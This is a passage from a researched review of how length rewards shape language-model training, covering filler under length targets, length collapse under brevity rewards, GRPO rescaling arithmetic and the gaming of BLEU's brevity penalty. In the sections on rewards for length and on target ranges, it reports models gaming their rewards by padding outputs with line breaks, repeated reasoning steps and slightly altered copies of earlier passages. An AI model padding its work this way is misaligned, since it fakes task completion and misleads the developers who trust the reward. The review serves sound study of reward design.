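Yes, models did this in at least three training projects. When rewarded for length, they filled the space with line breaks, repeated steps or lightly reworded copies of earlier passages. Two of these projects also withheld reward from outputs that were too long, so a two-sided target doesn't prevent filler. The reports give few numbers, so it's hard to say how common filler is. In a fourth project, a length target improved the answers, though they contained some repetition.

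### Rewards for more length

The length bonus for mathematics in the previous section is an extreme case. When *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* tested it, 52.9% of outputs hit the length limit by step 54 of training. Output length clearly grew out of control, but an attempt at a hard problem can also hit the limit, so we can't tell how much of the extra text was filler.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate long worked solutions to mathematics problems, then used reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no length term, solutions grew until many no longer fitted in the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once), and accuracy fell.

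To stabilise the length, they designed a "cosine reward" with three properties. A correct solution always earns more than a wrong one of acceptable length. Among correct solutions, shorter ones earn more, which saves computation. Among wrong solutions, longer ones earn more, which is meant to keep the model thinking about problems it hasn't solved. For a solution of length $L$, the reward is

$$R(L) = r_{\text{end}} + \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

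Here $r_{\text{start}}$ is the reward at length zero and $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward as the length approaches the maximum. In the main runs, the reward went from 2 to 1 for correct solutions and from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. Any solution that reached the limit of 14,336 tokens got −10. The formula gives these values:

| Tokens | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
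| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10 | −10 |

Tripling a wrong solution from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens raises its reward by about 7, while the same change lowers a correct solution's reward by only 0.7. The two reward curves have the same shape, but the one for wrong solutions covers ten times the range. If extra text doesn't affect the probability $p$ that the answer is correct, adding text below the limit raises the expected reward whenever $10(1-p) > p$, or when $p$ is below about 91%. Filler therefore raises the expected reward on most problems, with the largest gains on those the model almost never solves.

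The training runs fit this calculation. With enough training, the model lengthened its solutions to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues also found that the reward pushed length up more strongly when training accuracy was low, which led to more repetition. The model wrote "alternatively," less often too, which they took as a sign that it was trying fewer new approaches. This measure is rough because a model can change approach without using the word.

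To fix this, they added an n-gram penalty, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The penalty subtracts 0.05 from the reward for every token in a 40-token run that has already appeared in the same solution. At its steepest, the cosine reward rises by about 0.0011 for each token added to a wrong solution, so the penalty for a copied token is about 45 times the most that token can add to the reward.

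Yeo and colleagues compared two runs that both started from the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and used the cosine reward, one with the repetition penalty and one without. The run with the penalty produced shorter solutions and did better on the researchers' benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that the extra text was mostly useless, but it comes from only one pair of runs.

The penalty worked best when training applied it to the repeated tokens instead of the whole solution, presumably because this identifies where the error occurred. Training can also discount the penalty, so that tokens far before the repetition are penalized less. In a separate set of shorter runs, accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems was 55.7% without a discount and 58.0% with a slight one. A stronger discount gave 57.8%, but scores on the other three benchmarks fell below those without a discount.

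An exact-match rule is also easy to evade. A model that copied a long passage but changed every fortieth token would never repeat 40 tokens in a row, so it would receive no penalty.

### Target ranges

*Chart-RVR* describes models with about 3 billion parameters that answer questions about charts. Each output names the chart type, reconstructs the underlying data table, reasons in steps and gives an answer. The length reward is 1 for outputs between 150 and 400 tokens and 0 otherwise. The trouble came from the 150-token minimum, which gave small models that don't reliably write out their reasoning an incentive to produce much more of it.

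Besides the line breaks, the filler included reasoning steps repeated word for word several times. This usually happened early in training and could make the model collapse and never recover, because the padded outputs still earned the full length reward.

The developers replaced the single threshold with a stepped reward of 0.5 from 100 tokens and the full 1.0 from 150, so that the model could lengthen its reasoning gradually. They also gave zero reward to outputs with more than five line breaks in a row.

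An invented example shows what each repair does in group-relative training. *Chart-RVR* samples four outputs per question and divides by the group's standard deviation only when it is above 1. For the small differences in this example, an output's advantage is therefore just its reward minus the group mean. Suppose the four outputs differ only in length and filler, and the newline rule cancels the length reward:

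| Output | Advantage, single threshold | Advantage, stepped reward | Advantage, stepped reward and newline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tokens, no filler | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.13 |
| 90 tokens, no filler | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.13 |
| 110 tokens, no filler | −0.25 | +0.13 | +0.38 |
| 160 tokens, many of them line breaks | +0.75 | +0.63 | −0.13 |

With a single threshold, training reinforces only the padded output. The stepped reward also reinforces the honest output of 110 tokens, but the padded one still has the largest advantage. Only the newline rule gives the honest output a larger advantage than the padded one.

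Neither repair catches repeated steps. A separate reward may discourage some repetition, because it compares each of the first three reasoning steps with the corresponding step in a reference solution. It compares all later steps as a single block, where repetition is probably harder to detect. *Chart-RVR* doesn't compare runs with and without the repairs, so we don't know how much either one helped.

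*LongWriter-Zero* is closer to a length-matching penalty because its target depends on the prompt. A language model estimates a suitable word range for each request, so a request for a 3,000-word essay gets a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words. The developers warn that a model can easily reach such a target by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so they added a penalty for passages that overlap in meaning. This penalty is part of a second reward component that also checks the output's format.

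The developers anticipated and observed this problem. Despite penalties on overlapping sentences and repeated n-grams, the model sometimes inserted slightly altered copies of earlier passages to meet the length requirement. They added a stronger, multi-stage detector and say their countermeasures substantially reduced the most common exploits but didn't eliminate them. This is a direct case of filler under a two-sided target. However, the developers don't say how often the copying occurred or whether it would have been rarer without the length reward. Models also repeat themselves when no reward encourages it, as in the medical lists.

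*LongWriter-Zero* scores length, writing quality and format separately, and rescales each score within the group of outputs before averaging them. This may have strengthened the incentive to fill the length target. As with the standard deviation in group-relative training, the rescaling can magnify a small shortfall in length, which increases the reward for adding the last hundred words. The same rescaling applies to the format score, which includes the repetition penalty.

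Despite the remaining filler, human annotators generally preferred the essays to those of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. But they judged each essay as a whole, which is only a loose test for filler, and the automatic judge's instructions explicitly allow "properly justified repetition".

### A length target that improved the answers

The main experiment in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* gives the strongest evidence against expecting filler everywhere. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems without checking whether the answers were correct. An output earned 1 for presenting its answer in the right format, plus a length reward that peaks at a chosen share $p$ of the maximum length. If $x$ is the output's length as a share of the maximum, the length reward is

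$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

With the default $p$ of 0.5, the length reward rises from 0 for an empty output to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. An output in the wrong format can't earn a positive total reward. Based on the arithmetic in the previous section, this reward should be very easy to exploit, because it doesn't penalize filler itself as long as the format is right.

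Even so, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from an average of 36.6% to 56.8% on three mathematics benchmarks when trained on format and length. It reached 53.0% when trained on correct answers and 51.6% when trained on format alone. Adding the length reward to the format reward raised the average scores of all six models tested, by between 0.1 and 5.3 points. These gains would be hard to explain if the models had mostly filled the space with empty text.

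Output length also changed in a way that doesn't look like padding. Redundant text dropped sharply within about 15 steps, and average length kept falling until about step 30. Average length then grew by 14% in the later part of training, while average accuracy improved by 10.5%. Outputs grew most on difficult problems, where the model also used more words associated with checking its work and trying other approaches.

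But the length reward doesn't explain the early drop in redundancy, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the format. Outputs also became shorter in the runs without a length reward. The researchers also acknowledge that the model sometimes kept switching between approaches on complex problems without solving them. Some of these outputs repeated phrases, which the researchers say may be a way of exploiting the length reward.

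The run may also have been too short for heavier exploitation to appear. With 128 problems per step and eight solutions per problem, it produced about 100,000 solutions over 100 steps. The settings in Yeo and colleagues' comparison imply about 960,000 solutions, and they noticed the repetition only after enough training. The models, training methods and rewards also differed, so training length is only one possible explanation for the difference in exploitation.

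### Do these findings carry over to exact targets?

A reward that always increases with length encourages longer outputs up to the limit, but a two-sided reward, which peaks at a target length, can prevent this runaway growth. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, the researchers moved the peak of their length reward to the maximum length, so that long outputs were never penalised. Outputs quickly grew towards the limit, and the model began to run out of space. With the peak anywhere from 40% to 80% of the maximum, average accuracy stayed between 55.4% and 57.4%. With the peak at 10%, outputs kept shrinking and accuracy eventually fell.

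Below the target, however, both kinds of reward encourage the model to write more, and the incentive under an exact target isn't necessarily weaker. At half the maximum length, the cosine reward adds 0.0011 points for each extra token in a wrong solution, and a correct answer is worth 6.5 points. Aggarwal and Welleck's additive penalty shrinks by 0.0003 points for each token that brings the output closer to its target, but a correct answer is worth only 1 point. Relative to the value of a correct answer, their penalty rewards extra text nearly twice as much, but only until the output reaches its target.

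The evidence from rewards for more length should also apply to outputs that are still too short. The main difference is that with an exact target, filler raises the reward only until the output reaches the target. A target range sets a similar limit, but the model can stop at the lower edge. In *LongWriter-Zero*, a 2,700-word essay already gets the full length reward for a 3,000-word request, while an exact target would also reward another 300 words.

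Filler should be less useful for raising the reward in transcription. In the three projects with clear filler, the main content scores checked a final answer, compared reasoning loosely with a reference or judged the general quality of an essay. A score that compares a page with its reference word by word is more likely to fall when the output contains filler. The model also isn't given the reference length, although it can probably estimate it from the image. By contrast, *Chart-RVR* uses the same range for every question, and a request for an essay often states the number of words.

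In transcription, the risk of filler is probably greatest on pages that the model can barely read, where filler loses little reward, much as it did on the mathematics problems that Yeo and colleagues' model couldn't solve. A lenient length gate like Rangapur and colleagues' reduces the risk, because filling the second half of a page could recover only 3% of the content credit.

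## Do outputs collapse onto one length?

Models can learn to match a requested length to within about 3% on average, as they did in one project. Rewarding brevity can make them shorten their answers until accuracy falls by more than 20 points. Both count as length collapse, but they have different causes. Shortening answers that much is always a failure, whereas settling at one length is a problem only if the task needed a different one.

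### Hitting a requested length

The clearest case of settling is L1, the model that Aggarwal and Welleck trained with an additive penalty of 0.0003 per token. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length and trained it for 700 steps, drawing a target between 100 and 4,000 tokens for each problem. In each test, they gave every problem the same target of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens.

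The table shows how far the outputs were from their targets. The root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight. The last two columns are for a version that trained for another 500 steps.

| Test questions | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average error, longer training | Root-mean-square error, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
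| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The model trained only on mathematics, so larger length errors in other subjects are unsurprising. On knowledge questions, the errors occurred mainly at long targets, probably because long reasoning helps little with such questions. Longer training nearly halved the average error on these questions, so the model was presumably learning to use up its tokens whether or not a question needed them.

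The same formula doesn't always produce this result. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward and weight on a 32-billion-parameter model, with targets from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. The model's mathematics and coding rewards rose, but it didn't learn to match the requested length. The length penalty fell much more slowly than in the team's trials with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, and the team tested the finished model only at the 10,000-token target.

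Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that a larger weight might have helped, and they also say that the runs were too short for the length penalty to level off. The second explanation seems more likely, because the weight wasn't small for targets of this size. An answer 5,000 tokens off loses 1.5 points, while a correct answer earns only 1.

### Easy and hard problems

A fixed length lowers accuracy only slightly on average. The exact-length version of L1 scored about 1 percentage point below a model trained from the same starting model, with an equally small context window but no length target. Most of that gap came from AIME, a very hard mathematics competition where an unconstrained model can write much longer solutions. On the 2025 competition, the exact-length version solved 12.3% of problems with 1,024 tokens and 22.5% with a larger budget, while the unconstrained model solved 25.4%. The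 competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 22.5% and 25.4% is about one problem.

The longer training that improved adherence also slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this to the model having less freedom to exceed the budget on the hardest problems.

A fixed length wastes computation on easy problems. The extra tokens may not be filler, since words associated with checking and correcting appear about twice as often per token in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. But counting these words doesn't show whether the checks were useful.

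The maximum-length version of L1 handles this better. Its reward is

$$R = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(L^* - L) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5. It earns the full 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens under the limit, and nothing if it is that far over. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

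This version matched the accuracy of the unconstrained model, sometimes with half the tokens that the exact version used. It also did better when the two versions used similar amounts of text:

| Version | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 758 | 41.2% | 9.2% | 70.6% |
| Maximum length | 720 | 46.2% | 11.9% | 78.3% |

A maximum length lets the model stop early on easy problems and still use the full allowance on hard ones, which probably explains part of the gap. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the maximum-length version started from the exact-length one and had 120 more training steps. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on both rewards in the same order. It had about 300 steps on exact lengths to learn control, then about 100 on maximum lengths to cut unnecessary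 reasoning.

### When a steady length is a fault

Producing 1,000 tokens on every problem is a success if the user asked for that length, but a fault if the target stands in for quality, because a short memo and a long report shouldn't have equally long summaries.

A penalty on the absolute gap between output and reference length can push a model towards one length even when the references vary. Suppose a model can't tell whether a request has a reference of 50, 100 or 400 words, and each is equally likely. If content scores don't depend on length, the model minimises its expected penalty by always writing the median, 100 words. Its average gap is then 117 words, compared with 144 if it always wrote the mean, 183 words. The effect weakens as the prompt reveals more about the right length.

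The risk is therefore greatest when developers set one target length for every output, as Li and colleagues did for their summaries. It should be smaller in transcription, because the image shows roughly how much text the page holds. Even a shared target may not remove all variation in length. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, every mathematics problem had the same target, but outputs still grew most on the difficult problems.

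### Shrinking until the work is no longer done

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, ran the most direct test of how a length reward can make outputs too short. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 15,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, for 1,200 steps. In the main comparison, everything stayed the same except the penalty on wrong answers. Leaving out a fixed bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

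$$R = c + 0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

with a maximum of 8,192 reasoning tokens. The middle term is a brevity bonus for correct answers. The last term applies only to wrong answers, and its weight $\beta$ was 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10.

Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed when average reasoning length falls below a threshold (for example, 500 tokens on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average total tokens, including both reasoning and the final answer. The model started at 88.8% accuracy and 5,553 tokens.

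| Step | $\beta=0$, one run | $\beta=0$, another run | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
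| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed. The collapse began between steps 600 and 800 for a weight of 0.01, at step 800 for 0.05 and at step 1,000 for 0.10. By the end, these runs had lost 22 to 26 points from their best scores. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, starting between steps 600 and 800, and lost 28 points.

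The surviving run did worse than the table suggests. By step 1,200, its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, had fallen to 33.2% from the original model's 55.3%, about where several collapsed runs ended up. On AIME 2025, it had fallen from 30% to 10%. Shrinking outputs can therefore sharply reduce accuracy on hard problems while scores on an easier test still look fine.

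### Was the penalty on wrong answers to blame?

Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length penalty on wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that removing it is necessary but not sufficient. They may be right that such penalties are dangerous, but these five runs are weak evidence. If chance alone had picked the one run that avoided collapse, there would be a 40% chance that it was one of the two without the penalty.

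The printed formula also conflicts with their explanation. They argue that the penalty makes long wrong answers score worse than short ones, so the policy learns to stop earlier. But the last term of the formula is largest for an empty answer and zero at the maximum length, so as written it rewards longer wrong answers. The formula may be a misprint. If it isn't, something else must have pushed the policy toward shorter answers, most obviously the brevity bonus on correct answers, which all five runs shared.

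Some of the results fit the formula as printed. Among the three runs with a penalty, those with larger weights produced longer outputs at steps 400 and 600, and the run with the largest weight collapsed last. But the two runs with no penalty differed from each other by 1,900 tokens at step 400, so this pattern may be noise.

Another comparison in the study points towards the brevity bonus. The study tested GRPO-LEAD, a published reward that, by the study's printed formula, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length and favours short correct answers. Accuracy under this reward still fell from 88.8% to 55.8%. The study also reports that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others, but these counts add up to 14 and the study describes 11 configurations.

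L1 is a counterexample to the broader claim. Aggarwal and Welleck applied a continuous length penalty to right and wrong answers alike, and their model trained for 700 steps, and then for another 500, without collapsing. However, their penalty has a target length. Shortening an output that is already below the target lowers the reward, whereas a brevity bonus keeps growing until the length reaches zero.

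### Why a tiny weight can have full strength

GRPO's rescaling of rewards helps explain why a weight as small as 0.01 might matter. In the earlier group of four correct answers, the advantages ran from +1.34 to −1.34 whatever the weight on length, so a penalty of 0.01 gives the same advantages as one of 0.3. The same holds for a group of equally wrong answers if the penalty applies to them. The size of the length differences cancels too, so answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would get the same advantages as answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000.

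These advantages stay bounded as the lengths become more alike, although Lee and colleagues say they grow without limit. Their formula for a group of two gives exactly 1 however close the lengths are, and with 16 answers no advantage can exceed about 3.9. The advantage per token of difference does grow, and the training pressure doesn't fade as the remaining differences become trivial.

The result changes when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose four answers have length penalties of $0$, $0.1a$, $0.2a$ and $0.3a$, and only the first and last are correct. Most of the standard deviation, which is about 0.5, now comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. The table shows the gap in advantage between the two correct answers.

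| Weight $a$ | All four answers correct | Two correct, two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.68 | 0.006 |

In a mixed group, a small weight does mean weak pressure, which may reconcile the arithmetic with *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025). The paper warns that a large per-token penalty may make a model collapse into short, incorrect outputs, and says that a small one puts correctness first.

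How often length alone determines the advantages therefore depends on how hard the problems are. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, 99.7% of groups of 16 contain both correct and wrong answers. If it solves the problem only 20% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 2.8% of groups. Uniform groups are much more common on easy problems. Qwen3-1.7B began with 97.7% accuracy on the easiest level of MATH-500. If it solved a problem at that rate, all 16 answers would be correct in 69% of groups. In those groups, the brevity bonus alone would determine the advantages.

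This supports the claim in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) that combining length and correctness in one reward can cause length collapse on easy tasks. It also means that restricting a length reward to correct answers removes the pressure in groups where every answer is wrong, but leaves it in groups where every answer is correct. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) recommends that restriction after predicting that a plain weighted sum of correctness and conciseness would probably cause collapse.

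The arithmetic explains only part of this. As accuracy on easy problems falls, more of their groups become mixed, and the correctness reward should counter further shortening. In Lee and colleagues' collapsed runs it didn't restore the lost accuracy, perhaps because the model was producing too few long solutions to reinforce.

### What weakens the pressure

Groups that mix right and wrong answers are the main protection, but they protect less when nearly all the answers are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives a prompt solved 95% of the time a weight of about 4.6, compared with 2 for a prompt solved half the time. The division magnifies small length differences in the nearly all-correct groups by the same factor.

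A KL penalty can also slow the drift. It penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from. The penalty grows as the policy moves further away, while the push from length in uniform groups stays the same size, so the two can balance. But a strong KL penalty also holds back useful learning. When Jaghouar and colleagues increased theirs to prevent a general breakdown in training, which wasn't specifically about length, the breakdown came later but learning was slower.

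Leaving out the division is more direct. In the all-correct group, the advantages would then run from +0.0015 to −0.0015 with a weight of 0.01, and from +0.045 to −0.045 with 0.3. A small weight would have a small effect, as its designer probably expected. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and variety when a learned model supplied noisy, fine-grained rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and reliable. *Chart-RVR* divides only when the standard deviation is above 1.

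Dividing within groups can also help. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found that it improved a 2-billion-parameter model trained on recommendations, which were scored by the share of people who had named each item. The division could also give one person's vote the same advantage as the votes of all 40, and one training run without length control diverged. Using the standard deviation of the whole batch avoided this magnification. The paper treats the magnification as a worst case, given the smaller model's improvement and a run with length control that trained normally.

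*GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately, which ended a training collapse in mathematics that occurred under ordinary GRPO. The method is not a simple remedy for length pressure, though, because a separately rescaled length reward has full strength in every group, including mixed ones, unless developers apply a smaller weight after the rescaling.

### Shrinking without a length penalty

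Outputs can also shrink when the reward has no length term, as the model's answers did in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. That model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. The full method kept length stable by combining a length penalty with credit for substantive reasoning steps.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model on correctness alone. By step 1,000, its outputs were 26% shorter than the original model's, at the same accuracy of 88.8%. The limit on output length during training may be one reason. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that most length-control methods train in a much shorter context window than the original model had, which may favour short outputs regardless of the length reward. L1 was trained in a window of about 4,000 tokens, down from 24,000.

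Another possible reason is that wrong answers tend to be longer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found this under GRPO in a model of the same size and family as the one Lee and colleagues trained. If so, reinforcing correct answers also reinforces shorter ones. Developers can therefore overestimate how much a penalty shortens outputs unless they compare the results with a run that has the same token limit and no length term.

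## Can a length rule be met on average and broken in each case?

Yes. BLEU, a machine translation score from 2002, penalises short output only when the translations of the whole test set are too short in total. A system can therefore drop one sentence and make up the length by writing too much elsewhere, and researchers have found real systems that gain from this. Scoring each sentence separately prevents this, but in one well-studied case it made the translations too short overall.

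### How BLEU treats length

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) bases its score on n-gram precision, the share of a translation's n-grams that also occur in a human reference. It takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, work through a machine-translated sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami. Of its 18 words and punctuation marks, 15 match the four reference translations, as do 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 runs of four. The precisions are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20, and their geometric mean is 0.42. The translation leaves out the prisoner's name but gets no length penalty, because it is as long as the shortest reference.

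Precision alone favours short output, since even a two-word stub can match perfectly. Recall would normally correct this, but BLEU allows several references with different wordings, and recall over all of them would reward a translation for listing every synonym. Papineni and colleagues added a brevity penalty instead, which multiplies the precision score:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

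Here $c$ is the total length of the translations in the test set, and $r$ is the total length of the references, using the reference closest in length for each sentence. Long output needs no separate penalty, because unmatched words already lower precision. Callison-Burch and colleagues call the brevity penalty a "stop-gap measure" for the lack of a recall measure.

Papineni and colleagues had a reason for using totals. If they had averaged a penalty over sentences, small differences would have cost short sentences too much. One missing word gives a factor of 0.78 for a five-word reference, but 0.95 for a 20-word one. They wanted to allow "some freedom at the sentence level", and this freedom can be large:

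| | Reference words | Output words | Brevity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A, scored alone | 20 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Sentence B, scored alone | 20 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Both together | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |

The extra words in sentence A lower precision, since at least ten of them can't match. But a system can raise its score by writing more where matches are likely and less where they aren't.

### Three questionable gains

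Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008), in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, describe three cases from their own work in which this freedom produced questionable or absurd results.

One significance test found each of two versions of a system significantly better than the other. The versions scored 29.6 and 29.3, with outputs 2% longer and 3% shorter than the references, respectively. The test replaces one sentence at a time in one version's output with the other version's sentence, then checks whether BLEU rises. Because the first output was longer than the references, replacing a single sentence with a shorter one never triggered the penalty for short output. In the other direction, each longer sentence presumably reduced a penalty that already applied.

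Another case used Arabic news and weblogs, translated into English either by a separate system for each genre or by one system tuned on both. The length ratio in the table is output length divided by reference length, using the shortest reference for each sentence.

| Test texts | BLEU, one system | Length ratio, one system | BLEU, separate systems | Length ratio, separate systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
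| News | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The single system did worse on each genre but better on the two combined. It wrote too much for news, which was easier to translate, and too little for weblogs. On weblogs alone, a length ratio of 0.87 cuts the score by 14%. In the combined set, the surplus from news offset most of this shortfall, so the penalty was only 3%.

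The brevity penalty explains only part of the reversal. Dividing it out leaves about 32.5 for the single system and 31.7 for the separate ones, so most of the gap comes from precision. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, give the relevant algebra. If sentence $i$ has $m_i$ matches among $w_i$ words, precision over the whole test set is

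$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\cdot\frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

This averages the sentence precisions, weighting each by how much the system wrote for that sentence. The single system wrote more for news, which gave its best work more weight.

In their last case, Chiang and colleagues gave a Chinese-to-English system rules for skipping words and let tuning decide how often to use them. The system deleted 7.7% of the words in the test set, and BLEU rose from 39.3 to 40.1. This gain may be partly deserved, since some Chinese particles have no English counterpart and the number of matches also rose. To control for this, they trained another version that could only translate a sentence completely or delete it completely. It deleted sentences containing 8.6% of the words and still scored 39.1, which wasn't significantly below the original. It translated each sentence independently,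 so it couldn't have moved the deleted content into other sentences.

### Capping the credit for each sentence

Their repair is small. The strict brevity penalty caps each sentence's length at the length of its reference before adding the lengths up:

$$BP_{\text{strict}} = \exp\left(1-\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i \min(c_i, r_i)}\right)$$

In the example with outputs of 30 and 10 words, the long sentence now counts as 20 words. The capped total is 30 against a reference total of 40, so the penalty is 0.72 instead of 1.

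The change fixed most of the problems they had found. Neither system in the significance test was now significantly better than the other. After retraining with the strict score, the separate systems came out ahead on news, on weblogs and on the combined set. The system that deleted whole sentences fell to 34.5, against 36.9 for the original, and after retraining with the strict score it deleted no test sentences. Word deletion, however, fell only to 5.0%, with no significant effect on the score.

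The strict version still computes precision over the whole test set, so it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Its average correlation with human rankings of translation systems was 71.9%, compared with 67.1% for BLEU. But a higher correlation is weak evidence that a score resists exploitation, because another metric that Chiang and colleagues proposed reached 78.9% with settings that reward useless extra words without limit. They suspect that the sample had too few systems and suggest adding some with very short or very long output to such comparisons.

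### The same problem in another evaluation

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) found similar cases in *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*. In the track for system combination, where a program merges the output of several translation systems, the significance test again showed two systems to be each better than the other, with BLEU scores of 0.2611 and 0.2532. The contradiction disappeared under the strict penalty.

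They also took one of four human translations, deleted 10% of its words or 10% of its sentences, and scored the rest. BLEU stayed at a perfect 1.0 in both cases. Their version uses the shortest reference for each sentence, and the intact sentences were probably often longer than that, so the extra length would have offset the deletions. With the closest reference instead, the scores fell to 0.90 and 0.89. The strict penalty lowered them further, to 0.89 and 0.88.

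But the strict penalty still left some systems ranked wrongly. Zhao and colleagues rated how much of the meaning each system preserved in 20 sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5. The combined system with the highest BLEU got 3.0, while another combined system with a lower BLEU got 3.6. The strict score also put the first system ahead, 0.2758 to 0.2560. That system mostly copied a single system whose output for the whole test set had 21,524 words, while the shortest of the four reference translations had 25,222. The strict penalty lowered the copied system's score by nearly two points, but it still ranked above the two other individual systems in the check, both of which preserved more of the meaning.

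### When each sentence has its own penalty

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) found in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* that scoring sentences one at a time can cause the opposite failure. Translation systems of the time combined several component scores, and developers tuned the weights on a small set of translated sentences. One popular tuning method compares pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence, so it needs a score for a single sentence. Ordinary BLEU is often zero for one sentence, because it requires at least one matching run of four words. The method therefore used BLEU+1, which adds one to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams.

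The resulting translations were 1.9%, 4.2% and 4.8% too short on three tuning sets. The total length was exactly right on all three when BLEU was computed over many sentences instead.

Nakov and colleagues identify two main causes of the shortfall in length. The first is that adding one to both the match count and the word count raises precision without changing the brevity penalty, and this helps short outputs most. With 3 of 5 words matching, precision rises from 0.60 to 0.67, but with 12 of 20 it rises only to 0.62. The second is that a sentence-level score doesn't account for total length. It favors slightly short sentences, because extra words lower a sentence's precision and can't raise its brevity factor above 1. The small shortfalls accumulate because no long sentences offset them. Nakov and colleagues also found some signs of bias in the tuning method, but changing how it selected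 pairs made little difference to BLEU.

They tried several repairs to the score. The table shows the length ratio on the tuning set, followed by the change in BLEU on the test set. The first dataset has four references per sentence. The second is made up of talks with one reference each. The third swaps the tuning and test sets of the second.

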